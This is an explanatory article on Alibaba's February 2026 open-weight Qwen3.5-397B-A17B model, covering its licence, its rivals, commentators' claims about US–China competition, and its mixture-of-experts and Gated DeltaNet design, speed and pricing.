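# Qwen3.5 and the US–China competition in open-weight frontier models

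## The February 2026 release and the competition it entered

The Chinese company Alibaba released the large language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as a free download on 16 February 2026. In Alibaba's own tests, it scored close to the leading models of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not offer their best models for download. Many commentators took the release as a sign that China leads in downloadable AI and is gaining on the United States in AI generally. Three days before the release, the Pentagon had posted and then withdrawn a list naming Alibaba as a company that aids China's military.

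### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the next token well. Once training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines or a partner's. Customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and pay by the token. The developer can raise the price, change the model or refuse a customer. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights as files. Anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer's knowledge and train it further for their own purposes, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt,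 Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of Chinese open models, describes degrees of openness between closed and open-weight, and uses "open-weight" only for models whose weights are free to download, use and modify.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is free to download but hard to run. Its files take up 807 gigabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen3.5* (2026). The firm Unsloth offered compressed copies of between 94 and 462 gigabytes, which store each weight less precisely. Alibaba's sample commands for the full model spread it over eight graphics processors, the expensive chips on which most AI runs. Many users will therefore still rent access, but they can do so from companies other than Alibaba. Microsoft's catalogue entry *FW Qwen3.5 397B A17B* lists the American hosting firm Fireworks AI as the seller.

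Alibaba and much of the press call such models "open source", a term from software, where it means that programmers can read, change and share a program's code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has written one for AI. It keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, and it requires developers to publish the model's weights and training code and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models meet that standard. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested existing models against the definition passed Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit laboratories, and failed Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

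Some critics find even this definition too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) objected that it lets developers withhold some of the training data, which he regards as a neural network's source code. The Open Source Initiative rejects this view. It argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that a stricter rule would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law often forbids sharing records.

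Qwen3.5 does not count as open source on either view, because Alibaba described its training data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text, images and video, with more multilingual and scientific material than before and stricter filtering. "Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term, and Jeffrey Young's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* (2026) also applies it to Qwen and DeepSeek. *Openness Index V1.0*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores access to the weights separately from disclosure of data and training methods. An outsider with the weights can test what the model does, but cannot check the training data for the test questions or for the outputs of a competitor's model.

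Alibaba issued the weights under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence from January 2004. Its terms, reproduced in the SPDX licence catalogue's *Apache License 2.0*, give every recipient a worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable right to copy, modify and redistribute the work. Recipients also get a licence to any of the contributors' patents that the work necessarily infringes, but they lose that patent licence if they sue over patents in the work. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. They may put their own terms on their modifications, so a company can build a closed product on top of Qwen3.5 and sell it. The licence sets no limit on purpose, revenue or nationality, but it excludes the use of Alibaba's trademarks and disclaims all warranty.

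Other Chinese licences are less permissive. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, requires attribution from any product that uses its Kimi K2 model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights at all, so the legal force of all these licences is uncertain. This matters little to someone who only wants to use Qwen3.5, because either the licence permits the use or no permission is needed.

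### Alibaba and the Qwen line

Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, China, is best known abroad for online shopping. It is also the country's leading cloud provider, renting computing power to other businesses. The Qwen team is part of the cloud business, and its free models can bring in paying cloud customers.

The team's first model, Tongyi Qianwen, appeared on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Qwen2 followed in June 2024 and Qwen2.5 that September. Alibaba restricted the use of some Qwen2.5 models but released the next generation, Qwen3, under the Apache 2.0 license. Qwen3 came out on 29 April 2025 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Fortune (2025) reported that all of the Qwen3 models announced that day were open. Two months earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said the company's "primary objective" was artificial general intelligence,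 loosely a machine that matches people at most mental work.

Alibaba did not release the weights of every later model. In September 2025 the team previewed Qwen3-Max, which had more than a trillion parameters and was its largest language model to date, VentureBeat reported. Epoch AI's database entry, *Qwen3-Max*, gives the release date as 24 September and lists the weights as closed. The Max tier stayed closed until August 2026, when Alibaba published the weights of a successor, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. When Qwen3.5 came out, the company was therefore selling access to its largest model while publishing the weights of its smaller ones.

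Alibaba (2026) said in its announcement that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B matched the performance of the much larger Qwen3-Max. If so, in February the company gave away a model that performed about as well as the one it had been charging for since September.

### What Alibaba released on 16 February

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is named for its size: 397 billion parameters in total, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only a small part of the model. It accepts text, images and video and answers in text. Alibaba says it supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 in Qwen3. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, is 262,144 tokens, and users can extend it to about a million with extra configuration. Alibaba published the weights on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, and on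 ModelScope.

RTHK's *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026) reported Alibaba's claims that day that the model was 60 per cent cheaper to use than its predecessor and eight times better at processing large workloads. Within a day, Artificial Analysis had run its own tests and, in *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), ranked the model third among open-weight models, behind two Chinese rivals. At that point, only Alibaba was selling access to it.

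Alongside the downloadable model, Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Plus, which customers can use only through its service. People were confused from the start about how the two were related, partly because Alibaba's press statement said the open model was "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus. Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) accordingly reported that Alibaba had open-sourced Qwen3.5-Plus, but Willison counted two models, "one open weights, one proprietary".

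Qwen's model card, the documentation page that accompanies the weights, describes Qwen3.5-Plus as the hosted version of the 397-billion-parameter model with "more production features". Those features are a default context window of one million tokens and built-in tools that the model uses when it judges them necessary. Junyang Lin, whom *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) lists as a core contributor, gave Willison's readers the same explanation. He said the tools were web search and a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run small programs.

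Some trackers list Plus as a closed model. Epoch AI, for example, labels its entry *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* "closed weights", although the title names the open model. According to its database documentation, Epoch AI classes a model as open-weight if the public can download the weights, and as "API access" if people can use it only through an interface. Plus adds a longer default context and tools, and nobody can download that version, so it counts as closed even though the underlying model is, by Alibaba's account, the one on Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot confirm that the two sets of weights are identical. A league table may list the same trained model twice, once as an open Chinese model and once as a closed one, and a score for Plus may include help from tools that the downloadable model lacks.

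### The rival models

Alibaba published its scores next to those of three closed American models. The wider field in February 2026 looked like this:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Size or position that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba, China | Open | 397 billion parameters, 17 billion active |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | Open | 744 billion, 40 billion active |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | Open | 1 trillion, 32 billion active |
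| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax, China | Open | Marketed on its low price |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | Open | 671 billion, 37 billion active |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, US | Closed | In Alibaba's comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | In Alibaba's comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, US | Closed | Successor to Opus 4.5, not in Alibaba's comparison |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | Closed | In Alibaba's comparison |
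| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | Open | Top-ranked American open model in December 2025 |

The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5...*, a news report on the release, described the Chinese models GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 as recent arrivals, while DeepSeek, which had released V3.2 on 1 December, was late with its next large model. The Chinese companies compete with one another at least as directly as with American ones, though Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba is an investor in both Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

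The United States has few strong open-weight models. In early December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues found 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. The best closed American models still scored slightly higher than the best Chinese ones, but the margins were so small that the site listed them all as tied for first.

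Nearly every comparison between the two countries, including this table, also compares open models with closed ones. The strongest American models are closed and the Chinese models in the table are open, so a single set of scores cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of openness. Some Chinese models, such as Qwen3-Max, are also closed, but they get much less attention abroad.

### How DeepSeek-R1 made open weights political

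Until January 2025, Chinese open-weight models interested mainly specialists. American export controls had restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. Many Chinese laboratories had begun by building on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT License, which is as permissive as Apache 2.0 but has no patent clause. R1's ability and DeepSeek's efficiency shocked investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered what Meinhardt and colleagues call the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

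Governments and rival companies responded to R1 within months. China's premier, Li Qiang, had already invited DeepSeek's founder to a high-level symposium after the company's previous model drew notice, and in July 2025 Beijing published an action plan that promoted open-source AI across borders. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, opened its Ernie 4.5 in June. In the United States, OpenAI announced plans for a more open model, a change of strategy that Fortune linked to the releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba, and released gpt-oss-120b later that year. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that DeepSeek developed R1 with little, if any, direct government support. They also observe that users adopted its models because they were free, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though not the best at everything.

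Qwen3.5 arrived a year later, when both governments were watching for such releases. By Alibaba's figures, it was close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models on public release at the time. But Alibaba chose the tests and the models for comparison, and Anthropic had already replaced one of those models with Opus 4.6. It is also hard to judge the competition between the two countries from this release. A country can trail at the frontier and still supply the models that most of the world's developers build on, and it can publish an excellent model while lacking the chips to train the next one.

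## What commentators concluded from the release

Journalists, analysts and developers drew five conclusions from Qwen3.5 in February and March 2026. They held that a free Chinese model now equalled the best closed American ones, and that China's open-weight releases were not slowing. They also held that a company could now own a model as good as those it rents, and that good design had mattered more than size. The fifth conclusion was that American chip controls had failed, or had pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. Most of these commentators relied on the same table of test scores, which Alibaba published with the model.

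### The evidence available in the first weeks

News outlets attributed the benchmark scores to Alibaba. Reuters, in *Alibaba Releases Quen 3.5 for Independent Work Across Desktop and Mobile* (2026), wrote that the company "claims" to beat major American models on several benchmarks. SiliconANGLE, in *Alibaba releases multimodal Qwen3.5 mixture of experts model* (2026), limited the claim to "some tasks". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *Alibaba's Latest Open-Weight Qwen3.5 Enters a Crowded Field*, warned that Alibaba had run the comparisons itself and that nobody had independently verified them.

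Caixin reported Alibaba's claim that the model matched Gemini 3 Pro, but an AI-generated digest on the same page stated this as fact and added that the model "surpasses GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 in benchmark tests". The digest also wrongly dated the release to the Lunar New Year of 2024.

Besides the Artificial Analysis ranking, there was some other outside evidence. Willison asked the model for his usual test drawing, a pelican on a bicycle, and it drew the pelican well but left the bicycle's frame incomplete. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that reviewed developers' posts from 13 to 16 February, found praise for the model's vision but also reports that it had failed at drawing tasks and at tests like Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business.

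Longer trials came in March. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, tested the Qwen3.5 family over several days and called it "a clear upgrade over the previous version", with better style and stronger multilingual work, though the small models still tended to overthink. Willison (2026), in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, wrote that the models "appear to be exceptionally good" but said he had not spent enough time with them. He mentioned trying only three of the smallest.

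An experienced reviewer can tell from a few days of use that a model works and that it improves on a predecessor they know well. But ranking it against closed rivals on long professional tasks takes many controlled runs, and none of these reviewers reported any.

### Parity with closed American models

The trade site AI News (2026) made the strongest claim of parity, writing on 17 February of "performance parity" and inferring that companies could trust open-weight models with core business work. Its support came largely from social media. A commentator it identified as Anton P. said Qwen3.5 was "trading blows with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 across the board" and that open-weight models had gone from catching up to leading, but cautioned that "the real test is production". Another commentator, TP Huang, had been unimpressed by earlier large Qwen models and found this one "reasonably better".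 Unsloth, which distributes compressed copies of the model, also claimed parity, but Latent Space labelled that a marketing claim.

Alibaba itself had claimed less, describing the model as "rivaling leading frontier models." Latent Space pointed out that the company did not claim the best results across the board, least of all in coding. The Decoder read Alibaba's table and found Qwen3.5 first in following complex instructions but behind in reasoning and coding. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, counted 28 of 44 vision tests on which it beat all three American models. On language tests it usually beat at least one of them but not all three. *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* (2026), a developer's article on Hugging Face, judged the model "remarkably well-rounded" but best only at following instructions.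 Even taken at face value, Alibaba's table shows a model that is competitive but not equal across the board.

Others questioned the table. A day after the release, Nathan Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that Qwen3.5 "has been plagued again with numerous complaints of benchmaxing", meaning that its developers had tuned it to do well on known tests. Lambert works on the open Olmo models at the non-profit laboratory Ai2 and calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates, so he had no obvious motive to disparage Qwen3.5. He argued that the leading American laboratories have a better sense of which abilities matter in practice, that public tests are easier to overfit to, and that an average over many tests can hide one terrible result. He therefore bet that the Artificial Analysis index makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

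Lambert reported no tests of his own on Qwen3.5, and he conceded that some of its odd behaviour on unfamiliar tasks might come from faults in Alibaba's API. Users' complaints are a reason to doubt the scores, but only tests that Alibaba could not have prepared for would show whether that doubt is justified.

The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, noted that Google released Gemini 3.1 three days after Qwen3.5 came out, and that Gemini 3.1 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in the same weeks. Commentators who spoke of parity in late February were therefore comparing Qwen3.5 with American models that their makers had replaced or were replacing.

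### The pace of Chinese releases

The Decoder wrote in a headline that "China's open-weight model race is far from slowing down", citing the number of strong models that had appeared within a few weeks. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, listed ten notable open-weight releases between 27 January and 17 February. Eight were Chinese, and the others came from Arcee AI in the United States and Cohere in Canada. The commission's staff told Congress that Qwen3.5 "extends China's lead in open-weight AI models". They also incorrectly called it Alibaba's first vision-language model; the company already had a separate Qwen-VL line.

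The Lunar New Year explains part of the rush. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), Chinese companies treat the holiday as a launch deadline because a strong release gets attention while people across the country are at home on their phones. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) adds that rivals wanted to publish before DeepSeek's rumoured V4. Three crowded weeks before a holiday are weak evidence of the pace over a year. ChinaTalk gave Qwen3.5 one sentence in a long roundup and treated DeepSeek as the company to watch.

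Recode China AI called Qwen3.5 perhaps the most ambitious of the new open models but not the strongest. It was ambitious because it was trained on text and images together from the start and uses such a small share of its weights for each token. The newsletter considered GLM-5 stronger. GLM-5 led the open models on the Artificial Analysis index, followed by Kimi K2.5 and then Qwen3.5. This ranking counts against Alibaba's position within China but supports the case for China's strength in open models, since all three are Chinese.

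Commentators disagreed more sharply over whether the releases were bringing China closer to the American frontier. Recode China AI put the best Chinese laboratories within three months of the United States and said February might prove a turning point. Lambert accepted that Chinese models had taken the place Meta's Llama once held among open models. But he had seen a new open model cause the same excitement every four to six months, and he thought the gap with the best closed models was steady at about six months. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East concluded that the gap was narrowing, citing a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Chinese systems trail by only months. His remark describes the gap at a single date, so it doesn't show whether the gap is narrowing.

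Then the Qwen team began to break up. Its technical lead, Junyang Lin, resigned on 4 March, and other senior members followed, including the heads of Qwen's coding models and of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Willison, citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, reported that Alibaba's chief executive had addressed an emergency staff meeting, and hoped that Qwen3.5 would not be the team's "swan song". Alibaba promised more investment and had senior management supervise the project more closely. Within three weeks of the release, it was uncertain whether Qwen, one of the main contributors to China's run of open models, would keep up its pace.

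### Owning a model instead of renting one

VentureBeat, which writes for corporate technology buyers, argued that "the model you can actually run, own, and control" could now compete with the models companies have to rent. It welcomed the permissive licence and noted that many large companies already operate the kind of server the model needs. AI News added that a company running the model itself does not have to send sensitive data to anyone.

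The two outlets disagreed about the hardware. AI News wrote of commodity hardware, such as Apple's Mac Ultras. VentureBeat warned that even a compressed copy needs about 256 gigabytes of memory, and realistically 512, which rules out an ordinary workstation. Both had a point. Latent Space found developers running copies with each weight rounded to four bits on Apple machines, using about 225 gigabytes, but serving a company's whole staff is much more demanding than answering one person. Compression can also reduce accuracy. One user complained that nobody had benchmarked two of the common four-bit formats against each other, so buyers could not assume that Alibaba's scores applied to a compressed copy.

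VentureBeat also blurred the distinction between the downloadable model and the hosted one. It listed a context window of one million tokens among the benefits of avoiding a proprietary API, although by its own account only the hosted Qwen3.5-Plus had that window. It repeated Alibaba's claim that the model costs one-eighteenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro, but that ratio compares prices for hosted access and uses Alibaba's price for mainland China, 0.8 yuan ($0.12) per million input tokens. Recode China AI found a price of $0.40 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, which makes Qwen3.5-Plus between a fifth and a sixth the price of Gemini 3 Pro. Some developers thought even $0.40 was high for a model that was supposed to be so cheap to run, and pointed to what Moonshot AI and Z.ai charged.

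The Decoder wrote that Chinese AI companies "haven't cracked the US enterprise market yet", although they were reportedly gaining ground with cost-conscious startups. The investor site Parameter attributed American caution to worries about data privacy and fear that Washington would later restrict Chinese models. It cited the Pentagon's withdrawn listing of Alibaba as a sign of that risk. Running the weights on its own servers largely resolves a company's privacy worries but does not protect it from future restrictions.

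The exceptions included Airbnb, which uses Qwen as one of 13 models behind its customer-service agent. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, later cited the company as an example. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "very good", fast and cheap. When members of Congress took an interest, he had to explain that Chinese companies could not see Airbnb's data.

Lambert's view of the market helps explain why both sides could find examples. He argued that once open models can do a task, they make it far cheaper, but that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so many people, himself included, still pay for closed models. On this view, VentureBeat's argument holds for a company with a settled, repetitive job, such as answering customers' questions, but is weaker for one that wants the most capable system available.

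### Design against size

Several commentators took Alibaba's statement that Qwen3.5 matched the much larger Qwen3-Max as proof that good design matters more than size. The commission's staff credited the mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model's work among sub-networks called experts. Alibaba had increased the number of experts from 128 to 512. The Hugging Face article went further than Alibaba, finding that Qwen3.5 "significantly outperforms" the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max in every area.

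The Decoder reported that, besides changing the design, Alibaba had trained the new model on considerably more data, filtered that data more strictly, and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. The Qwen team credited the expanded reinforcement learning with most of the improvement over Qwen3. The Decoder also specified that Qwen3.5 matched Qwen3-Max-Base, the larger model before post-training. If the two were equal at that point and the finished Qwen3.5 was ahead, post-training would explain the lead, and the design and data together would explain how Qwen3.5 matched a larger model.

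Other evidence from the same weeks suggests that size still matters. The open models ranked above Qwen3.5 on the Artificial Analysis index are both larger. GLM-5 has nearly twice as many parameters, and Kimi K2.5 has about two and a half times as many. Alibaba also told Caixin's readers to expect a more powerful Qwen3.5-Max. Qwen3.5 overtook an older, larger Alibaba model, but a larger model trained in the new way might be better still.

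Some developers also asked how many tokens the model needed to reach its scores. The total computing for an answer depends on both the computing per token and the number of tokens, and Alibaba's efficiency figures covered only the computing per token. One user posted the long internal monologue that Qwen3.5 produced before returning a simple greeting. If it does the same on harder questions, the extra tokens will offset some of the computing that its design saves.

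### Chip controls

Some commentators concluded that American chip controls had failed, but this conclusion had the least to do with Qwen3.5. Alibaba did not say in its announcement which chips it had used for training, so nobody could tell from the release how far the controls had affected the company. Z.ai's models were a better example. Recode China AI reported in February that Z.ai had adapted GLM-5 to chips from Huawei and two other Chinese suppliers, though a model that runs well on Chinese chips may have been trained on others. When a successor, GLM-5.2, topped the open-weight rankings, Tom's Hardware wrote that the controls were meant to prevent such a result and had "evidently failed".

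Tom's Hardware also gave counter-evidence, reporting that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has roughly 60 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has projected that the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best as early as 2027.

Lambert was puzzled that open models had stayed so close when the top American laboratories had "vastly more resources". He tentatively suggested that each equal step in ability requires multiplying the computing power used, so a laboratory with several times its rival's computing power gains only a modest lead. The controls could then succeed in keeping chips from Chinese companies and still leave Chinese models close behind.

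The milder version of the claim, that scarcity made Chinese developers efficient, had some indirect support. Members of the Qwen team told 36Kr that they had worked with "far fewer resources than competitors", and Lin had said in January that the team was "stretched thin" because meeting delivery demands took most of its resources. Neither statement mentioned export controls. Alibaba gave a commercial reason for the design, saying that cost, more than capability, keeps most customers from deploying AI. Recode China AI pointed to another incentive, since most consumer chatbots in China are free and their owners have to absorb the cost of every answer. ChinaTalk did argue that Chinese companies must be making up for restricted access to Nvidia's chips, but it was writing about video models and thought the companies were relying on huge collections of video, not more efficient designs.

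## How Qwen3.5 was built, the computing it took and the question of distillation

Alibaba described Qwen3.5's design in a release post, a model card and a configuration file. It had not published a formal technical report when SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, summarized those documents. Alibaba gives the model's exact dimensions but describes the amount of training data only as "tens of trillions of tokens", and it does not disclose the chips or the total computing used. Outsiders can therefore calculate closely how much computing the model uses for each token, but can only estimate how much its training took.

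### How a token passes through the experts

Qwen3.5 represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 60 layers. The first part of each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The second part, which holds most of the weights, transforms each token's list separately. In a conventional "dense" model the second part is one large network, and every token goes through all of it. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.5 has 512 smaller networks there, the experts, plus one that every token uses. A token passes through them as follows:

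1. A small matrix, the router, turns the token's 4,096 numbers into 512 scores, one for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the ten experts with the highest scores and skips the other 502.
3. Those ten and the shared expert each transform the token's list.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the sum on. The next layer has its own router and its own 512 experts.

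Training adjusts the routers together with the experts, so nobody assigns subjects to particular experts. *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰*, a Korean review of the design, notes that Qwen3 used 8 of 128 experts for each token and had no shared expert. Each token uses about 2 per cent of the selectable experts in Qwen3.5, down from about 6 per cent in Qwen3.

The published dimensions account for the numbers in the model's name, which are 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion, or 4.3 per cent, active for each token. If each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 1,024, the usual arrangement in Qwen models, it has 12.6 million parameters. The 512 experts in each of the 60 layers then hold about 387 billion parameters, or 97 per cent of the model. Each token uses 11 experts per layer, which together hold about 8 billion parameters. Most of the other 9 billion active parameters are in the vocabulary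 tables and the parts of each layer that connect tokens, which every token uses.

This design saves arithmetic but not memory. The routers select experts again for every token at every layer, and a busy server processes many users' tokens at once. Almost any expert may be needed at any moment, so all 397 billion weights have to be in memory. At two bytes each, they take 794 gigabytes. The download is slightly larger, at 807 gigabytes, probably because it includes auxiliary parts and a few values stored at four bytes. A dense model with 17 billion parameters would need only 34 gigabytes.

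The full model fits on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, with room left for users' data, but it doesn't fit on eight of the older H100s, which have 80 each. Alibaba's own 8-bit version halves the memory needed to about 400 gigabytes. *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-GGUF*, by a developer who publishes as ubergarm, includes a 208-gigabyte copy at 4.2 bits per weight and a 148-gigabyte copy at 3 bits.

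### A fixed-size memory for long inputs

The experts process each token separately, so the model needs another way to link tokens, such as a pronoun and a name that appeared fifty pages earlier. Most language models use attention for this. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the key of every earlier token, then adds up the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best.

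The thousandth token requires about a thousand comparisons and the ten-thousandth about ten thousand, so doubling the input's length quadruples the total. The server must also store the key and value of every earlier token in the KV cache and read them all for each new token it generates. With long inputs, this reading can take more time than the arithmetic.

In 45 of its 60 layers, Qwen3.5 uses a Gated Delta Network instead of attention. The design comes from *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. A layer of this type keeps no list of past tokens. It keeps a table of numbers whose size never changes, and updates the table for each new token t by this rule:

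Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

- Sₜ₋₁ is the table before the token arrives and Sₜ is the table afterwards.
- kₜ is the token's key, which works as an address, and vₜ is its value, the content to store at that address.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that vₜkₜᵀ is a table linking the content to the address.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves unchanged whatever it multiplies.
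- βₜ, between 0 and 1, is the writing strength.
- αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the proportion of the old table that survives.

The layer computes the key, the value, αₜ and βₜ from the token's list of numbers. It reads from the table by multiplying Sₜ by the token's query.

The rule can be rearranged as Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ. Here Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the table currently returns for the key kₜ, and the update moves it towards the new value vₜ. Suppose the table returns 3 for a key of length one, the new value is 5 and αₜ is 1. If βₜ is 1, the table then returns 5 for that key; if βₜ is 0.5, it returns 4. Content under unrelated keys doesn't change. If αₜ is close to 0, the update erases nearly the whole table, which is useful when a text changes subject.

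Two earlier designs each used half of this rule. Mamba2 had only the decay, so it could not discard one item without fading all the others. DeltaNet had only the correction, which made it slow to clear out old material.

The update takes the same amount of work for the millionth token as for the tenth, but the table's size is fixed. According to Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, its dimensions limit how many items it can hold without interference. In Qwen3.5 each table measures 128 by 128.

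In their tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters, the gated model retrieved a number hidden in irrelevant text every time from 1,000 tokens, 92 per cent of the time from 4,000, and only 30 per cent from 8,000. Mamba2 managed 17 per cent at 8,000. The decay lowered the score on an easier retrieval task at 8,000 tokens, where plain DeltaNet scored 98.8 per cent and the gated version 91.8.

Alibaba kept ordinary attention in every fourth layer so that the model could still look up any earlier token exactly. The model's 60 layers form 15 identical blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Based on the dimensions in the model card, at two bytes per number, the 15 attention layers store about 8 gigabytes of keys and values for one conversation at the full 262,144 tokens, compared with about 32 gigabytes if all 60 layers used the same attention. The tables in the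 other 45 layers take up less than 0.1 gigabytes in total at any length. Computation still grows with the square of the input's length in the attention layers, which are a quarter of the total.

The Hugging Face article on the model called this hybrid "the big architectural bet". Alibaba had tried it before in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model. According to The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running models cheaply, Qwen3-Next did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B, which left it unclear whether the design would keep improving with more parameters and data. The newsletter says Qwen3.5 clearly shows that it does. The release does show that a strong model can use the design. But Alibaba also changed the data and the reinforcement learning, and it published no otherwise identical model with full attention, so it remains unknown whether the hybrid reduces quality, or by how much.

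### Speed and price

Alibaba measured decoding throughput, the number of output tokens a system produces per second for all its users together. Qwen3.5's throughput was 8.6 times that of Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens of context and 19 times with 256,000. Compared with Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest general-purpose open model of the Qwen3 generation, it was 3.5 and 7.2 times as high at those context lengths. The 8.6 figure is probably the source of the eightfold improvement that Alibaba advertised to the press.

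A fixed-size memory should help more as inputs grow, and both pairs of ratios roughly double from the shorter context to the longer one. The Qwen team explains in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a related model that also handles sound, that Gated DeltaNet reduces reads from the KV cache, which raises throughput and lets a server handle more requests at once. The smaller number of active parameters explains little of the gain over Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion, only 1.3 times Qwen3.5's 17 billion.

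Multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in a single pass, probably also contributes to the speed gain. Alibaba did not disclose the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests behind its ratios, so nobody can reproduce them. The gain should be smaller for short questions.

Alibaba also enlarged the vocabulary from about 150,000 tokens to 250,000. More words now have their own token, and Alibaba says this makes encoding and decoding 10 to 60 per cent more efficient in most languages. However, the model generates more tokens than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis counted 86 million output tokens when it tested Qwen3.5, 80 million of them for reasoning, compared with 63 million for Qwen3-235B. This 37 per cent increase would reduce a 3.5-fold advantage per token to about 2.6-fold per finished test. The complaint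 about Qwen3.5's long monologues therefore has some basis, although Kimi K2.5 used 89 million tokens and GLM-5 used 110 million.

The two sets of prices that circulated after the release were for different products. Alibaba charged $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B sold under that name, and $0.40 and $2.40 for Qwen3.5-Plus, the hosted version. The 86 million output tokens of the Artificial Analysis tests would cost about $310 at the first output rate and $206 at the second.

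Oddly, the version with more features costs a third less. Alibaba may want to draw developers to the product that only it can host. Neither price shows what the model costs to run, because a cloud company can sell access at a loss to attract customers for its other services.

### How Alibaba trained it

Alibaba previously trained separate models for text (Qwen3) and for images (Qwen3-VL). For Qwen3.5 it used early fusion, in which one model learns from sequences that mix text with pictures and video frames. A vision encoder turns the pictures and frames into lists of numbers like those for text tokens. Mixed data can leave chips idle because images and text require different amounts of work, so Alibaba divided the vision and language parts of the model among the chips in different ways. It says this kept training on mixed data almost as fast as training on text alone.

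Much of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, while a 16-bit number can take 65,536. The shorter format needs half the memory and makes calculations faster, but it rounds more coarsely, and rounding errors can make training unstable. Alibaba used 8-bit numbers for the intermediate results, the routing and the large matrix multiplications, and kept sensitive layers at 16 bits. It reports that this halved the memory for intermediate results and increased speed by a little over 10 per cent.

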